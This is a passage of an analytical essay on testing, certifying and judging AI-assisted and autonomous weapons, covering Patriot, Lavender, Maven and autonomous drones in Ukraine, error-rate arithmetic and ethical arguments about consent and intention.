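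Armies seldom tell anyone else about the faults they find, so two armies may each discover the same fault by killing someone. Cummings finds self-driving car companies secretive too, and expects them to learn slowly as a result. She writes that sharing accident reports was key to solving problems with new automation in commercial aviation in the 1990s.

Medical AI can also fail when it moves from the developer's data to a new hospital. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis alarm, already in use at hundreds of American hospitals, on patients at the University of Michigan. It missed about two-thirds of those who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. The alarm had not been tested well before its release, but patients' records showed who had become ill, so outsiders could measure the failure and publish it. Outsiders can rarely measure and publish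 the failures of a targeting system.

### Certifying the weapon instead of each attack

Cummings has proposed shifting attention from human control to certification. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she points out that people in control make terrible mistakes. In 1994, two American fighter pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown. Cummings doubts that a pilot under such pressure has meaningful control.

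She proposes that senior people certify in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and buyers would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that it identifies those targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped buildings. In 2019 she thought no system that relied on machine learning met it for moving targets.

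Certifying a weapon does not guarantee that people will choose the right target. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. A more accurate bomb would have hit the same building. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes when choosing targets, though she thinks it is at least clear who is accountable.

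Her proposal also depends on tests that don't yet exist. She writes that engineers do not know how to test learned systems for errors or predict when they will misidentify something. Until they learn how, her standard would have much the same effect as a ban on AI weapons that hunt moving targets, although she opposes a ban. Khlaaf and Myers West reject judging AI's safety by comparing it with people, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

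In her 2026 paper, Cummings calls for physical test ranges and for detailed protocols that countries could develop together, and complains that the US government has cut its AI testing staff. She goes further with generative AI in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, where she wants to keep it out of weapon control until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate. Some of her evidence of its weaknesses comes from GPT-4, and newer models reason far better. But her main condition still matters, because a newer model's errors may not be more predictable even if it makes fewer of them.

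### Reviewing a weapon after every use

Kwik accepts that testers will miss some faults and concentrates on preventing the same accident from happening twice. Rules usually require a new weapons review when engineers change the system or commanders change its use. In his clothing example, neither has changed, but the army has learned something about the drone that was true all along. He thinks this should also be a reason to review it again.

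Kwik proposes that armed forces collect evidence from each deployment, share it between units and revise their legal approval when a pattern appears. A platoon might dismiss one mistaken killing as a freak accident, but reports from several platoons in the same region would be harder to dismiss. Reviewers could then keep the drone out of that region while others investigated the cause. He also suggests that systems record all their inputs and outputs, much as an airliner's flight recorder preserves data for investigators.

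This resembles the way drug regulators keep watching a medicine after approving it. It would be a real improvement on a single review, but it depends on finding out who died, which armies often fail to do. Kwik also assumes that armies act in good faith, and even if they do, some of the evidence for the next review will come from deaths the weapon has already caused.

### Borrowing from civil aviation

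The Airbus engineers ask whether armed forces could adopt the assurance process that civil aviation is developing for machine-learning systems. That process calls for the evidence EASA wants about training data and unfamiliar inputs, and for a second round of tests after developers install the model on the equipment that will run it.

The engineers apply this process to two imaginary products. One helps a tanker aircraft locate another plane during refuelling. The other searches a drone's infrared images for vehicles, bases and weapons, and passes what it finds to a human operator. To prepare the drone system for deception, they would put decoys in 40% of the images used to test its robustness.

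Their safety assessment places the refuelling software at level D, for minor effects, and the target finder at level E, for no safety effect. The aviation software standard sets no objectives for level E, but the engineers recommend following the process anyway because it should make the system more effective. The E rating ignores anyone on the ground who dies because the operator believed a false detection, though it may be reasonable if the only concern is the safety of the aircraft. An army that borrows civil aviation's method would also need to assess the risk to people on the ground.

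Military systems may need updates more often than civil ones, and each update could require a new certification. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military aviation lagged behind civil aviation in writing suitable rules. *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation* (Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for assembling a military standard from existing documents, but notes that those documents mainly cover less critical and less autonomous systems.

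Levy and Perl's statistical certificate could supply the maximum failure rate that these processes lack. They observe that neither the EU AI Act nor the main American framework for managing AI risk sets one. Their method relies on a statistical assumption that some systems don't satisfy, and it still requires representative examples. For a weapon that targets people, testers would have to collect representative pictures of civilians in a war that may not have started.

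### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Automatic air defence is the best counterexample to the view that nobody can test a weapon well enough to let it fire by itself. A ship's Phalanx gun looks for objects flying fast towards the ship. Its sensors can measure speed and direction, and testers can check whether it hits practice missiles. Far out at sea, few harmless things behave like an incoming missile. Cummings notes that even an attentive person needs about half a second to react, so requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed.

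The American Patriot system also has a fairly narrow job, yet it shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. British investigators found that Patriot had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, partly because the stored criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was also probably not working. In the other case, involving an American F/A-18, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

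In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, explained why even rare errors by the Patriot missile system mattered so much. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq its crews faced only nine threatening ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriot could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times.

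To show that an air-defense battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile no more than once in a million observations, testers would need about three million trials without a mistake. Even at that rate, a war with several million observations would probably produce a few mistakes. The Patriot air-defense system had a well-defined purpose and years of testing, but even a low error rate could endanger friendly aircraft over Iraq because they far outnumbered enemy targets.

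### Do limits make testing adequate?

The ICRC's proposed limits on place, time and target type would reduce the variety of situations testers have to cover. They can also reduce the number of people a mistake could kill.

A test that is adequate for using an AI weapon in one place may be far from adequate for using it in another. Suppose a drone that hunts military vehicles has gone through 300 trials with civilian vehicles and attacked none of them. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. If an army sends it to a busy road where it will see 1,000 civilian vehicles, it might wrongly attack ten. If the army confines it to a desert area where it sees one civilian vehicle in every 100 missions, it should make no more than about one such attack in 10,000 missions.

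Some of these limits are also easier to verify than the network they restrain. Engineers can enforce a boundary and a time limit with conventional software, which they can check against written requirements. Kroll and Berzins describe a similar approach, in which engineers define a region of safe behaviour and keep a learned system inside it. They warn that the guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true. For example, families might flee across the desert, or an enemy might send false navigation signals that lead the drone over the boundary. A short time limit leaves less time for such changes, and a live link to a person who can stop the attack gives some protection if they happen.

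Limits on target type work best when a sensor can measure what makes the target lawful to attack. A sensor can detect a radar station's signal or measure the speed and path of a missile in flight. A tank is harder because the system has to recognise its shape, and an enemy can build a decoy. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on facts that may not be visible. It is unlawful to attack a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, even if he is in the same uniform and trench as a minute earlier, and keeping civilians out of the area doesn't protect him.

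Narrow limits and realistic trials can provide fairly strong evidence that a weapon is safe if it attacks missiles at sea or radar stations far from any town. They cannot provide such evidence for a weapon that selects people in a city, because it would encounter many thousands of civilians and testers cannot reliably reproduce the differences that matter.

A decision-support system that recommends people for attack may cover an entire city for months. An army could limit the places it covers and let each recommendation expire after a few days. If an analyst had to find fresh evidence to renew a recommendation, the army would have another chance to discover a mistake, although the software itself would be no more accurate.

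## If the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, is it wrong to refuse it?

Soldiers attack the wrong people too, and nobody measures their error rate before sending them into a city. Some roboticists, lawyers and philosophers therefore think an AI weapon only has to make fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace. If it does, they argue, an army that refuses to use it will kill civilians it could have spared.

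### The outcome-based case

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out this view in a 2010 paper. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait because an army can accept losing it, and it won't shoot to avenge a dead friend. Arkin also pointed out that people under stress tend to ignore information that contradicts what they expect, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

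Arkin had some evidence of how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property when there was no need. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", separate software that would block any attack that broke its coded rules. He didn't claim that a machine good enough to replace soldiers already existed, and he has supported a moratorium until one does.

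In 2013 the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that banning autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths, because the weapons might prove better than people at telling civilians from combatants. They expected the moral discomfort to fade as the public got used to machines that drive cars and perform surgery. The discomfort may fade, but that wouldn't make the weapons safe. Surgery is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because most surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves the controls.

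In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that opponents compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps his anger out of his decisions, when real soldiers are tired, biased and afraid. Heller grants that soldiers can also feel compassion, but he thinks it sometimes leads to bad decisions and does less good in combat than stress and anger do harm. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law of war better than people do.

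Heller is right that machines should be compared with real soldiers, but the machines in his comparison don't exist yet. Even a machine that feels no anger depends on people to decide what counts as a target and how much evidence is enough.

### Dombrovszki's double standard

The philosopher Áron Dombrovszki makes a different argument. He doesn't try to prove that autonomous weapons would save lives, only that their critics are inconsistent. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

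1. An objection can justify singling out autonomous weapons only if it doesn't apply equally to machines that people accept.
2. Critics say that these weapons could malfunction or fall to hackers, that they can't tell civilians from combatants or judge how much force to use, that nobody could fairly be blamed for their mistakes, that they can't act for moral reasons, and that they would make it easier to start a war.
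3. The first four objections apply to driverless cars as well. The last applies to every major military invention since gunpowder.
4. Unless someone finds a morally relevant difference, people should therefore either welcome both technologies or reject both.

The conclusion requires the objections to be about equally strong in both cases, but step 3 establishes only that they apply to both. A kitchen and a fireworks factory can both catch fire, but the factory needs stricter rules. The objection about starting wars doesn't apply to driverless cars at all, because they don't make any country more willing to invade another. At most, Dombrovszki has shown that critics treat autonomous weapons differently from other weapons.

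Dombrovszki's weakest premise is that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and would not carry weapons of mass destruction. He concludes that a malfunction would "cause damage only to the combatants in a battlefield", which would make the weapons safer for civilians than cars are. That may be true of a ship's gun in the middle of an ocean, but not of weapons used in Gaza or in the cities near the front in Ukraine, where soldiers and civilians are often a street apart. Even where everyone present is a combatant, some may be surrendering or on the attacker's own side.

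He also thinks that recognising a combatant is no harder than driving through a busy city, where a car has to understand a policeman's hand signals and expect pedestrians in the wrong place. In a footnote he admits that armies use camouflage and deception, but replies that everyone in a war wants a clear distinction between combatants and civilians. But a guerrilla who dresses as a farmer doesn't want that distinction, and Dombrovszki himself lists fighters without uniforms among the hard cases that Human Rights Watch raised.

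Dombrovszki wrote in 2021 that it was an empirical question whether driverless cars or autonomous weapons would reduce harm. For cars there is now a partial answer. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with crash data for human drivers. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but US regulators require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the evidence. Someone who trusts these cars more than an autonomous weapon with no comparable record isn't necessarily biased.

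Dombrovszki anticipates the objection that armies will misuse these weapons. He replies that people writing rules have to assume others will mostly follow them, since a ban would also be pointless if nobody obeyed it. That is a fair way to argue about what the rules should be. But a test based on outcomes has to include what armies will actually do, and some commanders will lower the standard of evidence to get more targets.

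The charge of double standards does succeed against some critics. Anyone who opposed a ship's missile-defence gun because it might malfunction, while accepting a driverless taxi that might run someone over, would owe Dombrovszki an explanation. (He also answers a philosophical argument that a machine can't kill for the right reasons, but that argument doesn't depend on how many mistakes it makes.)

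### How people get it wrong

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had moved away to avoid a missile, so when the crew entered the coordinates, their targeting system pointed to an empty field. They looked for a large building that matched the description they had been given from the ground and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its planned position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

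The hospital was on the military's list of protected sites. The crew had taken off in a hurry without that list. Their headquarters had the list and received the building's coordinates just before the firing began, but nobody there noticed the match.

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another bombing. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded into the car held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists investigated it. An Air Force inspector later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law.

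In both cases, people with expensive sensors and some time to think made up their minds too early, which supports Heller's low opinion of human judgement. But an autonomous weapon might not have done better. A program trained to recognise suspicious journeys could have flagged Ahmadi for the same stops that worried the drone crew.

A much simpler program could have saved the hospital in Kunduz by comparing the building's coordinates with the list of protected sites and blocking the attack when they matched. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, reaches a similar view in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions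 might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat.

Software that can only stop an attack is the easiest to defend by its results. When it wrongly stops one, the army usually loses a target, though troops could also be left without support they urgently need. An error by software that nominates targets may kill somebody who should have been left alone.

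### Is there a human error rate?

We can't tell from disasters like Kunduz how often people make such mistakes, because most strikes get less attention. The best available figure probably comes from the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who found that one in five of the coalition strikes they examined in northern Iraq had killed civilians. Some of the victims lived next to a real target, so not all of these strikes were cases of mistaken identity. But in about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no Islamic State target nearby. This suggests that roughly one strike in ten hit the wrong place or the wrong people.

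They obtained the figure by visiting bomb sites, interviewing survivors and officials, and checking what they heard against satellite images and military records. This is far better than counting from the air. But they covered only 103 strikes in three areas, and a fighter might have been present without the neighbours knowing. Even if the strikes were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 5% and 17% because of sampling error alone.

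Armies keep better records of their own dead than of the people they kill. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, about a quarter of American battle deaths. Investigators could tell who had fired because the vehicles, crews and ammunition were all American. But that quarter is a share of deaths, not of shots, and it was so high partly because the Iraqis killed few Americans, so it can't be compared with a figure such as "90% accurate" for a computer program.

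An army could test whether its software identifies combatants more accurately than its analysts by giving both the same past cases, without the answers, and comparing the results with what investigators later established. No armed force has published such a test.

### What the Lavender figures mean

The Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published the main account of Lavender in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he would spend about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male (passage reproduced in Longreads, 2024). The officers also said the army knew that the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases.

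The 10% error rate came from the army's own spot check. The sources cited by Ynetnews said an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output, judged it 90% accurate and then approved the system for extensive use. According to +972, the sample contained several hundred names. If it had 300, sampling error alone would put the true error rate between about 7% and 14%, so the size of the sample isn't the main problem.

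A bigger problem is that the unit could check the names only against other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* also cites reports that the army loosened its definition of a Hamas operative, which meant that police and civil defence workers could count. A looser definition can improve the accuracy figure without making anyone safer. Suppose that a check finds 100 errors among 1,000 names, and 40 of them are policemen. If the army starts counting policemen as operatives, the error rate drops from 10% to 6%, even though the same people are on the list.

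The sources also said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked, so this figure is not a count of wrongful strikes. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

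The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict directly on what the software does. Human Rights Watch (2024), which examined four digital tools used in Gaza, says Lavender rates people for suspected links to armed groups, which is closer to the officers' version. Both accounts of how carefully people checked its output could be partly true, since the IDF describes what its orders require and the officers describe what they did. Several officers telling a similar story is meaningful evidence, but outsiders can't question them or inspect the records. The 10% figure is best treated as a credible report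 of what the army believed about its own system.

Even taken at face value, it doesn't prove that Lavender was less accurate than people. The rough figure from Iraq was also about one in ten, though it counted strikes, not names. The officers said the army had previously been slower and more careful. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the sources told reporters that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to sign off on it.

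One of the officers gave almost exactly Arkin's reason for preferring a machine. Everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he said, but "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Another described superiors shouting for more targets. If these accounts are accurate, angry and frightened people still chose the cut-off and the time allowed for checking, even though the scoring itself involved no emotion. Having a machine do the scoring may also have made it easier for them to approve names that they would otherwise have questioned.

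*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), points out that the same kind of software could make an army more careful if its commanders set a high threshold for identifying targets. An analyst who used the time she saved to check each name more closely could well make fewer mistakes than before.

### Maven is faster than people, but was it more accurate?

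The American Maven system does at least have a published comparison with people. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

These numbers came from the unit using the software, which had little reason to make it look bad. But the army didn't publish the test images or explain how it chose them, and the figures don't show how often either the soldiers or Maven mistook a bus for a tank. The figures are also more than two years old, and computer vision has improved a great deal since, so they can't establish how accurate Maven is now. They do show that an army may find software worth using even when the software is less accurate than soldiers.

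Maven's attraction was speed. A targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves him 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. To make no more mistakes per hour than before, he would have to cut his error rate per target by more than 60%.

The figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours from the 2026 war with Iran comes from sworn testimony, so it deserves some trust as a measure of pace. It doesn't show how many targets were mistakes, or how many were selected by AI and how many were already on a list.

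### Drones that chose their own targets

Heller's 2023 article listed Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where armed forces had recently used weapons that had a fully autonomous attack mode. It is often unclear whether anyone had switched that mode on, though two reports published in 2026 are more specific.

The first concerns a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told *New Scientist* that ten small drones flew towards the front with instructions to attack whatever they found, and that two Russian soldiers died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones had no video link, so no live footage shows what they attacked or why.

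The story rests largely on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. He may well be telling the truth, but two deaths in one trial are too few to establish an error rate. When drones are set to destroy everything in an area, only the people who chose the area have distinguished soldiers from civilians. If a farmer had been there, the drones would presumably have attacked him too.

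The other report concerns an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They concluded that a Russian Molniya drone with no link to an operator had killed three civilians. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names the victims as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

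The investigators thought the drone was autonomous for several reasons. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. It contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images, which help a drone stay on course, and the code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They think an operator sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out an object such as a propane tank by itself.

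The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. How much it chose for itself is less certain, since it could also have flown to a stored location without recognising anything. The investigators belong to one side in the war. They showed reporters the computers inside two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

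*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a drone sent to attack a petrol station in a city. It hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, near people who were sheltering, and three people died. If this account is right, an error rate doesn't fully account for the deaths. The drone may have identified the station's propane tanks perfectly, and a test that measured only how well it recognises tanks would count the flight as a success or leave it out. Humans also chose to attack the station, and a more accurate drone would have carried out that decision more reliably. The explosion among the propane tanks might then have killed more people than the crash did.

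Attacks like this may become more common. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine has been testing its own in Crimea, and no deaths had been reported by late August. Until recently, both sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of a flight, after an operator had chosen the target. Rapid adoption should produce much more evidence about accuracy, but both armies have reasons to keep that evidence secret.

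### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

An error rate is a fraction of the strikes an army makes, so the harm also depends on how many it makes:

wrongful strikes = number of strikes × error rate

If people choose 100 targets and are wrong about 10% of them, the army makes 10 wrongful strikes. If software is wrong only 4% of the time but the army uses it to make 1,000 strikes, 40 of them are wrongful. The software's error rate is less than half that of the people, but four times as many strikes hit the wrong people.

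A defender of the software can reply that people making the same 1,000 strikes would have been wrong 100 times. That is the right comparison if the army was going to make those strikes anyway, for instance because 1,000 armoured vehicles were advancing on a city. In that case the software prevents 60 wrongful strikes. If the army would have made only 100 strikes without the software, using it adds 30 wrongful strikes.

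An army could also use better software to hit the same number of real targets with fewer wrongful strikes. People who make 100 strikes with a 10% error rate hit 90 real targets. With the software, the army could hit 90 in about 94 strikes, only four of them wrongful. The technology doesn't force it to make 1,000 strikes, but commanders in a war rarely ask for fewer targets.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021, half of which the military attacked. The first figure covers mostly peacetime, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Still, at those volumes, software that was wrong only 1% of the time would produce ten wrong targets in ten days, as many as people who were wrong a fifth of the time would produce in a year.

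By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said that Gospel, its system for proposing buildings and other structures to attack, helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Gospel may have reduced casualties per strike, but nobody has published the data that would show this, and total casualties also depend on how many targets are struck.

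Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the ICRC, says in Gault's *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026) that armies now create targets faster and attack them sooner, and that people are most inclined to trust a machine when they are tired, stressed and short of time. If he is right, the share of errors due to people will rise with the number of targets. The targets may also get worse, because an army that picks 100 people will probably choose those it has the best evidence against, and the next 900 are likely to be less important and harder to identify.

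The figures also leave out bystanders. Officers said the Israeli army often used Where's Daddy? to learn when a man had gone home, then bombed him there with his family. The IDF rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the officers' account is true, many strikes counted as correct would also have killed several people who were not targets.

### Would a faster war be a shorter one?

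Supporters of AI targeting can accept all of this arithmetic and still say that it stops too soon. Dombrovszki suggests that autonomous weapons could bring peace faster and with fewer losses. If so, a campaign that makes more wrongful strikes each day might make fewer in total. Suppose that people would make 10 strikes a day in a war lasting 300 days, and that software raises this to 50 a day but shortens the war:

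| | Strikes a day | Error rate | Length of war | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the targets | 10 | 10% | 300 days | 300 |
| Software, much shorter war | 50 | 4% | 100 days | 200 |
| Software, somewhat shorter war | 50 | 4% | 200 days | 400 |

The software makes two wrongful strikes a day instead of one, so the total falls only if the war is less than half as long. But civilians also die from hunger, disease and enemy fire. If these kill five a day, ending the war in 200 days instead of 300 saves 500 people. The shorter war could then be better overall, even with 100 more wrongful strikes, if those extra strikes killed fewer than five people each on average.

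The argument is sound if the war really does end sooner, but evidence for that is lacking. Israeli forces hit those 22,000 targets in the first ten weeks, and the war in Gaza went on until a ceasefire in October 2025. In Ukraine, both sides have adopted AI, and each side's gains in speed may largely cancel out the other's. Neither war proves that AI targeting prolonged the fighting, since nobody knows how either would have gone without it. But wars end when one side gives up or both accept terms, and destroying targets faster may not bring either closer. A general who predicts a short war should have to give reasons, particularly if he uses the prediction to excuse civilian deaths now.

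Autonomous weapons may also make wars more frequent. Heller, who defends them against nearly every other criticism, considers this the most persuasive one. If machines reduce casualties among a country's own soldiers, and even among foreign civilians, its leaders will find it easier to go to war. He adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect. That is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are unique, but anyone who judges them by outcomes has to count the extra wars, even if something else might also have caused them.

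The case for using the more accurate machine is strongest when the enemy decides how often it fires. A ship's crew doesn't control how many missiles are fired at it, so a defensive gun that makes fewer mistakes will generally save lives, and refusing it would be hard to justify. An army does control the length of its list of suspected fighters, so it could make fewer mistakes per strike and still kill more civilians by striking more often. To test the software, the army could keep the number of strikes the same and let independent investigators count the dead. If fewer civilians died, refusing the software would mean accepting avoidable deaths, and anyone who still wanted to refuse it would need a reason that didn't depend on mistakes.

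## Does it matter that the death is intended and the victim never agreed to the risk?

Patients who agree to an operation and passengers who board a plane accept a small chance of dying because they expect to benefit. An American drone crew killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul after mistaking him for a bomber. He had not agreed to any such risk and did not stand to benefit from it, and the crew meant to kill him. These differences would remain even if a machine made fewer mistakes than the crew.

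### Who agrees to the risk, and who gains from it

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people. Nearly everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so an absolute right would forbid driving to work. In a 2003 paper he therefore made an exception for risks that are part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, you and I may put each other at risk by driving because we are both allowed to drive and are both better off than if nobody did.

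Hansson was arguing against a common method of risk analysis, which adds up everyone's expected gains and losses. Under that method, a factory would be allowed to poison one family's well if enough other people profited. Hansson thinks it also matters whether the family benefits.

His test works fairly well for people in medicine and aviation who never gave their consent. Doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because the treatment is for her benefit and she would probably want it. Nobody asks people who live under a flight path for their consent either, and crashes kill some of them. When two aircraft collided over Cerritos in 1986, 15 of the 82 dead were on the ground. But those residents could also fly, vote for the government that set the safety rules, and sue if something went wrong. Consent in medicine is also less informed than a signed form suggests. A woman who goes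 for breast screening may not know that software will read her mammogram, and her main reason to accept it is that the screening is for her benefit.

A civilian whom an army might mistake for a fighter usually has no such reason to accept the risk. But someone living under occupation may want an army to drive the occupiers out badly enough to accept some danger from its bombs. A Ukrainian family benefits from air defence even though debris from intercepted drones can fall on its roof. It is much harder to see what a family gains when a distant country bombs their street to protect its own voters.

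Hansson's test can also conflict with a simple count of deaths. Suppose a city has 100,000 civilians, and analysts using older methods would wrongly kill 100 of them, scattered across the population. Software would wrongly kill only 50, but all 50 would be among the 5,000 people who fled there, because these people have often moved house and changed phones.

| | Wrongful deaths | Risk to a displaced person | Risk to anyone else |
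|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysts** | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Software** | 50 | 1 in 100 | None |

The software halves the number of deaths but makes displaced people's risk ten times higher. Anyone who judges only by total deaths should prefer it. Hansson would ask why displaced families should accept more danger so that their neighbours can be safer. Medical software can also be worse for some groups, but a patient who distrusts it can often ask for a second opinion.

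Lack of consent is an objection to endangering civilians in a strike, but not to killing enemy fighters. Nobody needs an attacker's permission to stop him, and many philosophers think that people who take part in an unjust attack lose their right not to be attacked. The civilians' lack of consent is a good reason to demand more of targeting than of a medical test with the same error rate, but it applies to artillery and snipers as much as to AI.

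### When death is the purpose

Everyone involved in reading a scan or planning a flight is trying to keep people alive, so a death means that the system has failed. In targeting, a death is often what the system is for. The traditional tool for thinking about this difference is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It says that a person may do something that has a bad effect as well as a good one if four conditions hold:

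1. The act is permissible in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for her pain, knowing that it might shorten her life, can meet all four conditions. A doctor who gives her an overdose so that death will end the pain fails the third. The usual example from war compares a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, with a pilot who bombs those people to frighten their government into surrendering. The same number of people may die, but the doctrine permits only the first raid. The legal rules of distinction and proportionality draw a similar line.

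A civilian killed by misidentification fits neither example. The crew in Kabul intended to kill the man in the white Toyota as a means of preventing a bombing, but they did not intend to kill an innocent man. If the bad effect is the death of that particular man, they fail the third condition. If it is the death of an innocent person, nobody intended it, but it was hardly a side effect, because they aimed the missile at him. Double effect can excuse the foreseen death of a bystander, but it does not excuse poor identification. The usual answer is to treat his death as a mistake of fact and ask whether the crew reasonably believed he was a threat and how carefully they had checked.

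An army can protect bystanders by choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until the target is alone. But only better identification can save a man whom the army has wrongly chosen as the target. The precautions that protect bystanders don't help him, and may make his death more certain.

Demanding stricter procedures when death is the aim isn't a prejudice against weapons, since Dutch law does the same in medicine. A doctor who ends a patient's life at her request must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and must consult an independent doctor. The law doesn't set these requirements for a surgeon proposing an operation that might kill the patient.

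A sniper intends to kill just as much as a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Intention can explain why killing needs stricter rules than medicine, but not why a machine should need stricter rules than a sniper, unless critics can show that using the machine changes the intention.

The ICRC argued in 2018 that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly which target it will attack, where or when, and so doesn't form an intention about each attack. Heller replies that this reasoning would rule out weapons and tactics that armies have used for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular.

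Heller's reply works when the user understands the class of targets. An officer who drops a torpedo intends to sink any enemy submarine in that patch of sea and can say why. An officer who tells a program to mark everyone with a risk score above 90 as a target intends to kill fighters, but she may not be able to describe the patterns the program uses to select people. In that case, her intention is only loosely connected to who dies.

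### Killed by something that cannot understand

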